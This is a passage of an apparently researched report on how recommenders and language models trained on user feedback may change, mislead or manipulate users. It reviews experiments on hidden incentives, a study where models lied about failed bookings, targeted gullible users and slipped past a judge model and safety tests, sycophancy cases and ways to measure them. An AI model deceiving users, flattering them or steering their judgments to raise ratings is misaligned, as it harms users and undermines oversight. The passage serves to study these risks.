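It is less clear how far the result applies to real recommenders. The rule guarantees that the recommender can polarize the reader and benefit from it, because it raises her interest in her own side without lowering her interest in anything else, and she never gets annoyed and leaves. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning over the deep Q-learning used in recent recommender research because the tabular method provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore comes close to calculating the best policy for an environment that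 its designers wrote, and it is weaker evidence about whether a commercial algorithm would find such a policy among millions of articles.

The best policy for the strong left reader depends on the factor p. This rough calculation assumes that the recommender knows her side from the start. Thirty left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks. If each right-wing article multiplied her left-wing click probability by 1.1, seven of them would raise it from 0.4 to the cap, and the whole episode would earn about 18 clicks. But if the factor were below about 1.026, even one right-wing article would lose more clicks than it gained, and the best policy would be to show her only left-wing articles.

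Two other findings also follow partly from the design. No policy could have polarized the centrist, so her treatment shows only that the recommender learned to recognize her. The strategy also appeared with four new types of reader, such as an "extremely left" one who starts at 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others. Since the recommender's only inputs are counts of articles and clicks, it would naturally treat a new reader like the training readers with similar clicks.

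Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the episode, then sticks with whichever source has earned the most clicks per article. It earned similar rewards to the learned policy, which they find worrying because training still kept converging on the polarizing strategy. The result could also be mildly reassuring, since a small penalty might be enough to remove the polarizing strategy's small advantage. As Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge, the baseline also polarizes the reader a little by accident, because about three of its ten random recommendations come from the side opposed to her.

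They based the rule on research in which people who saw a lot of content from the opposing side often became more polarized. They say that their model greatly simplifies that research and that the simulation can't show how user tampering would look on a real platform. In a 2020 review of the evidence, Kumar and colleagues noted that most large-scale experiments had found that recommendation algorithms had a fairly mild effect on political polarization, with results in both directions. If the effect on real readers is that small, polarizing them may lose more clicks than it gains.

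## Systems that shift their own data

In the polarization simulation, the recommender added up clicks over 30 articles, so its objective already included the later gains from changing a reader. A developer might try to avoid this by making the system myopic, so that it counts only the reward from the present step. Changing a user usually lowers reward now and raises it later, so a myopic learner should have no reason to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on very small problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They found that a myopic learner can still give up present reward for future reward, particularly when training is combined with a further round of selection.

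### Changing who uses a system, or what they want

*Auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is later used on snowy roads, its input data shift, but this isn't ADS because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A working collision alarm does cause ADS, because drivers brake when they hear it and avoid the predicted crashes. The alarm is designed to cause that shift. Krueger and colleagues worry only about shifts that raise a system's score in a way its designer didn't want.

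If x is the user and y is her response, the data can shift in two ways. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of people who use the system. A news site that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates, even if no reader's opinions change. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), where the same people respond differently to the same things. Krueger and colleagues give the example of fake news. People who have seen a false story once find it more believable the next time, and so are presumably more interested in stories like it.

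Either kind of shift could raise the budgeting assistant's average rating. If its most demanding customers cancel, the average goes up even though nobody's standards have changed. Only concept shift can involve a change in a user's evaluative state, so only it can be user tampering. To tell the two apart, the company would have to follow a fixed group of users, including those who leave.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

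Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. The learner *pursues* it if it behaves that way. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, or because it can gain more another way.

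A hidden incentive still exists, so hiding an incentive is less secure than not having one. For example, any predictor would score better if it memorized the answers to its test. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training, but a leak would reveal it. Similarly, if some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender would gain accuracy by driving the difficult ones away. A myopic algorithm doesn't optimize for that gain, but a developer who later changes the training method could reveal the incentive without changing the reward.

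Hiding a system's incentive to change users is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, because good arguments and evidence also change people's preferences, and a system shouldn't try to prevent that.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

If a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the learner may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built *unit tests*, which are environments so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed to them.

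In the test for reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and on its previous one. The agent can't observe the previous choice. The reward is

R = I(previous action was cooperate) − ½ · I(current action is cooperate) − ½,

where I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
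|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the present step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. A truly myopic agent should still defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperating fails the test because it represents giving up reward now to create a more rewarding situation later, as the budgeting assistant does if it uses part of a chat to lower the user's standards.

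The basic learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discount factor of 0, it learned to defect.

They then added *population-based training* (PBT), a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts every learner's settings. The ordinary training is the *inner loop* and the copying is the *outer loop*. The reward function was unchanged and the inner loop was still fully myopic, but many learners now cooperated. Cooperation was more common with larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

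### Why a myopic learner cooperates

One reason is that the outer loop can operate over a longer period than the inner loop. Suppose PBT compares learners every ten steps by their reward on the tenth. A learner that has cooperated throughout scores 0 and one that has defected throughout scores −1/2, so PBT copies the cooperator. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last T steps. With this outer loop, agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

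But PBT also produced cooperation when it copied learners after every step, where the outer loop's time horizon does not exceed the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's present and past actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it probably gets the higher reward that follows cooperation, and PBT credits that reward to the agent's current policy.

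Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over one of them. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because its earlier defection now lowers its reward, while the new one earns 1/2. Under these rewards, defection should then die out, although they describe a repeating cycle. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts to copy cooperators over defectors, and within a few more steps all five agents cooperate again.

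The correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which here just averages the rewards each action has earned. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. However, the agent repeats whichever action has the higher average, apart from occasional random exploration. It therefore usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. A random defection during a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and may raise the average for defecting enough to make the agent switch, but a few rounds of −1/2 then bring that average back down. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

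The Q-learning result is fragile because it depends on specially chosen starting conditions. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed the test, but only because the researchers gave the agent a false memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this kind of set-up, the agent always learned to defect. The PBT result did not depend on such a set-up, so it is better evidence that adding a layer of selection can undo myopia.

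### The same problem in prediction

A system that only makes predictions can still cause ADS, because its predictions can affect what happens next. In the unit test for supervised learning, a predictor guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each is 0. However, according to the paper's equations, a guess above 0.5 for y₂ makes y₁ exactly 0 at the next step, and therefore easy to predict. Otherwise, y₁ has variance σ². The paper's introduction reverses the two targets.

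Guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from the loss at the next step, so it lowers the total loss over time if σ² is greater than 0.25. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent, which only reduces the present loss, kept their guesses close to zero. With PBT and a large population, the guesses often rose.

### Driving readers away in a simulated news service

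Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position by predicting what she will click on, and she clicks on something. Users of her type then become more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the top article interests them, which produces covariate shift. Their interest in that type of article also increases, regardless of which type it is, which produces concept shift.

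Krueger and colleagues trained a recommender, a small neural network, only to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training (PBT), using 20 learners. Every ten steps, PBT selected the learners with the most accurate predictions. With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and users' interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

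More accurate recommenders might shift their users more anyway, so the researchers also compared systems with the same accuracy. PBT caused more shift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that it caused less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This is plausible, but high accuracy may also be partly a result of the shift, because an audience with only one type of user is easier to predict.

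The simulation can't show that real news services drive readers away, since its designers wrote the rules that make this possible. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The simulation adds to the unit tests by showing that PBT made a difference in a setting where nobody had designed a single action to be the wrong one.

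### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of copying learners, no learner returns to the same environment before the outer loop compares the learners.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates now gives up reward to improve the situation for whichever agent comes next. The benefit goes to a competitor, so PBT no longer favours cooperation. This brought the results of both unit tests close to those without PBT, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

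In the news simulation, context swapping had little effect on the amount of shift when combined with PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the audiences in different copies of the simulation diverge. If one audience is sports fans and another is political obsessives, a recommender that moves between them has to keep adjusting.

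### A/B tests as an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues didn't study chatbots, so what follows about assistants is partly inference. An assistant's outer loop would be any process that selects which version to keep after the versions have had time to affect their users. An *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to different versions, is an outer loop if the company keeps the winner.

Meta's social chatbots come close to the arrangement in the unit tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved them over 15 versions. The reinforcement learning was myopic with respect to the conversation, because it optimized only the next reply to a fixed piece of chat history. Meta then ran seven-day A/B tests that measured how many users engaged with the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch beat the baseline on both measures,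 with gains of up to 8.8% in the first and 19.4% in the second. Meta also used A/B tests to choose between training algorithms and fed new user conversations into the next round of training.

Users in such a test stay with one version for the week. If a character says something on Monday that makes a user more attached to it, and she returns on Friday as a result, that version gets the credit even though its training covered only single replies. But she may also return because the conversation was good, and we can't tell which from an increase in engagement. The longer test can also correct mistakes in the inner loop. Meta's twelfth version scored unusually well on the reward model, but the amount of engagement fell by 2.9% in the A/B test.

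An outer loop can work even if the model never changes. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimized the written instructions for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, software agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new instructions, and the company tested one to three candidates on users for about 48 hours. It excluded any candidate that did worse on tests for safety or sycophancy, then kept whichever most increased the share of users who returned the next day. The estimated cumulative gain was 13.2%, after correcting for the tendency of winning candidates to have been lucky.

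When a company selects on whether users return the next day, returning plays the same role as a rating. Zhu and colleagues defend this measure as a substitute for clinical measures, which are hard to collect at scale, and cite evidence that people who used Ash more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. This suggests that retention partly reflects benefit, but some users may still return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and a test for sycophantic replies wouldn't necessarily detect this.

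OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. The Decoder, summarizing New York Times reporting, goes further and describes daily and weekly return rates as the product's key measures of success. The Times also reported, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, that staff concerned about a model's tone in spring 2025 were overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI says it launched the GPT-4o update because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers had thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

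It is hard to say how much pressure such selection puts on an assistant to change its users. In the unit tests, PBT needed large populations and short intervals, whereas Meta and Slingshot compared only a handful of candidates at a time. The signal is also noisy. Only two of Slingshot's eight cycles produced a convincing gain on their own, so a small effect on users' standards could easily go unnoticed. But PBT makes random adjustments, while Slingshot's agents search transcripts for whatever seems to bring people back. If changing users is an effective way to bring them back, a directed search could find it with far fewer candidates.

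Companies could weaken the effect with a method based on context swapping, assigning each conversation to a random version of the assistant instead of keeping each user on one version for the whole test. If one version made a user more lenient, her ratings of the other versions would then rise too. But the same would happen if a version did her lasting good, so the test would undervalue an assistant that taught her to manage her own money. And if every version had the same tendency to lower users' standards, comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

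### Tests that favour easier requests

An assistant can also do better in an A/B test by changing what people ask it to do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer model succeeds with 70% of difficult requests and the older one with 30%. The newer model also writes more excellent drafts, which encourages people to bring it harder requests. After two rounds, its overall success rate is 81.1%, compared with 86.65% for the older model. A company that relied on the A/B test would keep the older model, even though it is worse at difficult requests and no better at routine ones.

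Li divides the difference between two models' results into a *performance effect*, which compares them on the same requests, and a *composition effect*, which comes from the change in requests. In the second round of the example, the newer model gains about 4.4 percentage points from better performance and loses about 15.6 because its users ask for harder tasks. A model could use the composition effect to raise its results by suggesting easy follow-up tasks. Li recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of request, which would expose that strategy.

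This is a form of covariate shift in which the mix of requests changes, rather than the mix of users. It wouldn't reveal a change in the user's standards, because the score in Li's main model depends only on the request and the reply. If a user came to rate the same reply to the same request more generously, this would count as better performance in the model.

### Retraining on data the model has influenced

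Companies also retrain their models on records of how people used earlier versions. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, represents this with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. (These are the model's parameters, not the user's evaluative state.)

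*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model that this process might produce. Retraining a *performatively stable* model on its own data would leave it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest possible error on the data it brings about, so it takes full advantage of its influence on that data. Retraining treats each new batch of data as given and searches for a stable model. Choosing between deployed versions by how well each does with its own users (A/B selection) is closer to searching for an optimal one. In the terms used by Krueger and colleagues, retraining alone would tend to hide the incentive to change users, while A/B selection would tend to reveal it. This connection is an inference that neither paper tests on an assistant.

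Retraining can amplify a model's influence even if the incentive stays hidden. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, then promotes videos with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. The average watch time is s + βf, where s is the part due to the video itself, f is the platform's prediction, and β is the strength of the platform's influence. Suppose s is 10 minutes and β is 0.5. If the first prediction is 10 minutes, people watch for 15. The retrained model predicts 15, people watch for 17.5, and with further retraining the predictions approach s/(1 − β), or 20 minutes. The final model is accurate, but half of the watch time it predicts is due to the platform's influence.

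The better videos still rank highest if β is the same for every video, but they may not if it varies. A video with s = 8 and β = 0.75 would end up at 32 minutes and overtake the first one. The same could happen with an assistant if one style of reply changes people's tastes more than another. Retraining on ratings could come to favour the more influential style over the more useful one, even though no training step rewarded influence as such.

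Hardt shows that *regularization*, a penalty on large predictions, can stop predictions from growing without limit even when the model's influence is strong. It can also restore the right order in the example with two videos. With Hardt's penalty set to 1, the formula becomes s/(2 − β), and the predictions settle at about 6.7 minutes for the better video and 6.4 for the other. But both predictions are now far too low, so a developer who judged the model by its accuracy would want to remove the penalty.

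Measuring β from real logs is harder than it looks from these sums, because people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses retraining when both kinds of change happen at once. If a company's users become more lenient over a year, the company can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the change its assistant caused.

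## What language models trained on user feedback have learned to do

The learners in the unit tests started with very little knowledge, and the simulated readers changed only in ways their designers had specified. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about people, so it may find ways to raise its ratings that nobody planned for. It can please a user by telling her what she wants to hear, mislead her about how things turned out, or change how she judges them. Researchers have good evidence that models learn to please and mislead users, but much less that they learn to change how users judge outcomes.

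### Four simulated services

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users and rated the replies.

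The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only examples marked good or bad, not comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. A thumbs button supplies such examples. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, then trained it towards those with especially high ratings and away from those with especially low ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

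| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do | How this raised the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes replies that support this | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice | Pleasing |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Pleasing |
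| Booking assistance | The model tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, discourage the trip, or carry on as if it hadn't tried to book | Mostly misleading |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to go ahead | Misleading, and changing an opinion |

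Before training, the model gave harmful replies only occasionally, mainly in the action-advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues had not assumed training would produce this behaviour, because KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the replies that received the highest rewards went directly against the model's safety training. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

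In the main experiments, every simulated user was "gameable" by design, meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. The results therefore don't measure how often real people would reward these replies. They show that if people do reward them, a model trained with a fairly crude method will learn to produce such replies.

Two of the learned behaviours come close to user tampering. In one, the model persuades a user that New York isn't worth visiting in this weather, so she no longer minds that she has no ticket. In the other, the action-advice setting, the simulation gives a user who goes ahead a good experience, which can raise her ratings for the rest of the conversation. In each case the model changes the user's opinion and gets a better rating as a result. But these conversations had only two turns, so the change didn't have to last, and the researchers call the action-advice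 set-up unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" because to them "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change, such as a change in someone's values. They accept that their results could also be described mathematically as changes to the user's reward function. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models didn't become much more harmful than with one or two steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about manipulation that takes months.

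### Targeting the users who reward it

Probably not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rated sound advice highly and only some were gameable. The opening text gave a clue to the type of user, describing gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

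Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, because encouraging everyone would lower ratings from the other 98% and encouraging nobody would forgo the extra approval from the 2%. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank. It also appeared when the opening text distinguished the groups in some way other than describing users as gullible.

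The model still needs a cue, which the researchers supplied in the first message. Real users may provide less obvious cues, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much more information than one paragraph provides. This is one reason to expect users' ratings to be easier to exploit than those of paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, though these can be effective. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

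Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, at most 2,000 of every 100,000 conversations are affected, and a company that samples at random will see mostly good advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even in models trained entirely on gameable users. With 2% gameable users, the scores were the same as the original model's.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, even though its training had included no written reasoning. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it about whether the model intended to manipulate users.

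### Safety training and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

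The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that graded harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In several settings, GPT-4o-mini removed a large share of the conversations, but the model being trained still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

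In the booking setting, filtering led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead influence what users wanted, by talking them out of travelling. The new behaviour was harder for the judge to spot, because a false claim about a booking is easy to recognize, whereas a remark about the weather in New York might be good advice. This is probably the most useful result in the paper for a developer worried about user tampering.

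### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personas each commented on both and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a variant called *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

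After training with text feedback, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o then checked their messages for various kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
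| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80.

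The abstract makes the link between success and dishonesty look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's posts won more readers even though they contained less disinformation. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of a more vivid style rather than what persuaded the audience.

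El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches from Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that persuasion learned from simulated customers works on real ones. It is weaker evidence about deception, because GPT-4o flagged so few of the trained model's pitches that misrepresentation can explain only a small part of the advantage.

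These experiments can show a model learning to please or mislead its audience, but they can't show it learning to change how that audience judges. The audience chose between messages without ever seeing how the product or politician turned out. Its personas also stayed the same throughout, so a model couldn't gain anything by making them easier to please next time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

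OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company uses ratings from real users in training. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

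OpenAI had combined several changes, including the new reward signal from thumbs ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other test results generally looked good.

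This supports the simulations on one point, since real ratings do seem to push a model towards pleasing people. The size of this effect is less clear, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, and the other changes may have contributed as much. The episode also gives no evidence of user tampering. The model was fully released for only a few days, and OpenAI reported nothing about whether its users came to judge replies differently.

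OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it also rewards an assistant for anything that makes people easier to satisfy in the long term.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They suggest that training for engagement could have caused the behaviour in one case. A few cases can't establish this, since companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable people.

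### Why Meta avoided direct training on user signals

Meta was more cautious about relying on users' reactions to train its social chatbots, and based most of the reward on the choices of trained annotators. It also trained classifiers to predict how real users would respond to a reply, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions mostly agreed with the model of annotators' preferences, but Nie and colleagues concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

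One problem was that feedback was delayed. Users often didn't rate a clarifying question and pressed thumbs-up only on the concrete answer that followed, so the classifier learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. A budgeting assistant trained this way would learn not to ask what the user owes on her card, even if knowing this would greatly improve its advice.

Another problem was that people tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the classifier came to associate this kind of flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues connect the problem with ChatGPT's sycophancy, but the mechanism may be different. A person who gives a thumbs-up as she leaves may be rating the whole chat rather than the farewell. A chatbot trained on the classifier's predictions could then exploit this error, raising its reward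 with pleasantries that didn't please, mislead or change any user.

The classifiers could also score well by recognizing the type of conversation, because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between types such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Another possible shortcut was to rely on how satisfied the user had seemed with earlier replies and give little weight to the latest one.

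Meta had already seen the effects of too much optimization in version 12 of its chatbot. A reward model trained on user traffic scored that version's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of cases, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Version 12's users also engaged less in the A/B test, and it used far more emojis than earlier versions. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning, and uses the classifiers of user reactions only to help choose which replies to fine-tune on. This optimizes the chatbot less strongly for user reactions, but the fine-tuning still favours replies that the classifiers predict users will like.

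Meta's experience complicates the worry about user tampering. Companies rarely train a model on users directly; they usually train it on a classifier's predictions of what users will like. Errors in those predictions may be much easier to exploit than the users themselves, and while they remain, a model may have little incentive to influence users. Better classifiers would remove these easy gains, and influencing users might then be one of the better ways to raise the reward.

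### How Claude's users rated disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really hers, or act against her values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that she is under surveillance, tell her that her partner is a narcissist, or write every message she sends him.

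The most common kind of severe case, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). It came mostly from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from Claude making things up.

To see how people rated such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions all had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so differences in what people use Claude for don't fully explain it.

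The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when a user's value judgments or actions had been distorted, often because the user had come to regret it. Some users, for example, had sent a message Claude had drafted and then complained that it didn't sound like them. So users tended to give low ratings when they had noticed the harm, as one would expect from the experiments on hindsight feedback, and high ratings while they still held a false belief.

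This is the best evidence here that misleading real people can earn good ratings, but only a correlation. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may give generous ratings whatever it says. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so there is no way to tell from it which reply the user liked.

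The researchers then tested whether a *preference model*, the kind of reward model used to train assistants, has the same tendency. They chose 360 invented prompts that were especially likely to draw disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a *best-of-N* test, the preference model scores N of the replies to a prompt and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger selection, so if the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they would become more common as N rose.

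The share of disempowering replies barely changed in either direction. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which seems to have prevented the strong pull towards disempowerment that the raw thumbs ratings would suggest. But it didn't reduce disempowerment either, so training an assistant with it as the reward would leave the problem roughly as it was. The test's prompts don't represent normal use, and the model that classified the replies sometimes classified them differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

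### Evidence that users' standards have changed

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users or from ratings that people gave soon after a reply, so it is more relevant to whether models mislead people than to whether they change them.

The Claude study has the most relevant data, but its method would probably miss successful user tampering. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, and they looked for distorted value judgments mainly through users' expressions of regret. A user who has sincerely adopted lower standards has no reason to express regret. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in the December sample, but they warn that this isn't evidence that there were none.

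They also found that disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One explanation they consider is that people grew more comfortable confiding in Claude and asking it for advice. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or new versions of Claude may have behaved differently. The data can't separate these explanations.

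Controlled experiments show that conversations with AI can influence people, although these experiments didn't involve training a model on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite one study in which people who had talked to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became less willing to make amends, and another in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions people expressed. Both effects make it more plausible that an assistant could change how its users judge it, though neither is a measurement of that change.

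A company could measure changes in how users judge assistants by asking both groups, at the end of a long A/B test, to rate the same set of past conversations with a different assistant. If one group gave higher ratings, the company would still have to find out whether those users had lowered their standards or had learned something true about what an assistant can do.

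## Which version of the user should judge

Suppose a company found that its budgeting assistant had changed how a user judges it. In June she says it has served her well, but in March she would have called the same service poor. The company would still have to decide which judgment the assistant should aim for. Carroll and colleagues developed the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) to study this choice. They compared eight objectives and found that each one either rewards influence that people might object to or leaves the assistant able to do very little.

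### A judge who can change

A DR-MDP gives each evaluative state θ its own reward function, R_θ. This function rates every possible event, including those that happen while the person is in a different state. So the woman can object in March to an assistant that would soothe her in June, even if she knows she would welcome it by then.

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original self. The two versions of Bob rate its actions like this.

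| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
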